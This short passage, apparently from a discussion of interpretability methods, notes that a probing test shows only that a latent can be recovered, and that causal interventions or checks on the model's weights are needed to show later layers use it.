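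Even then, the test shows only that a reader could recover a latent, and every later layer could still ignore it. To rule that out, researchers would need to intervene on the latents that pass, or check whether the model's own weights respond to their atoms.
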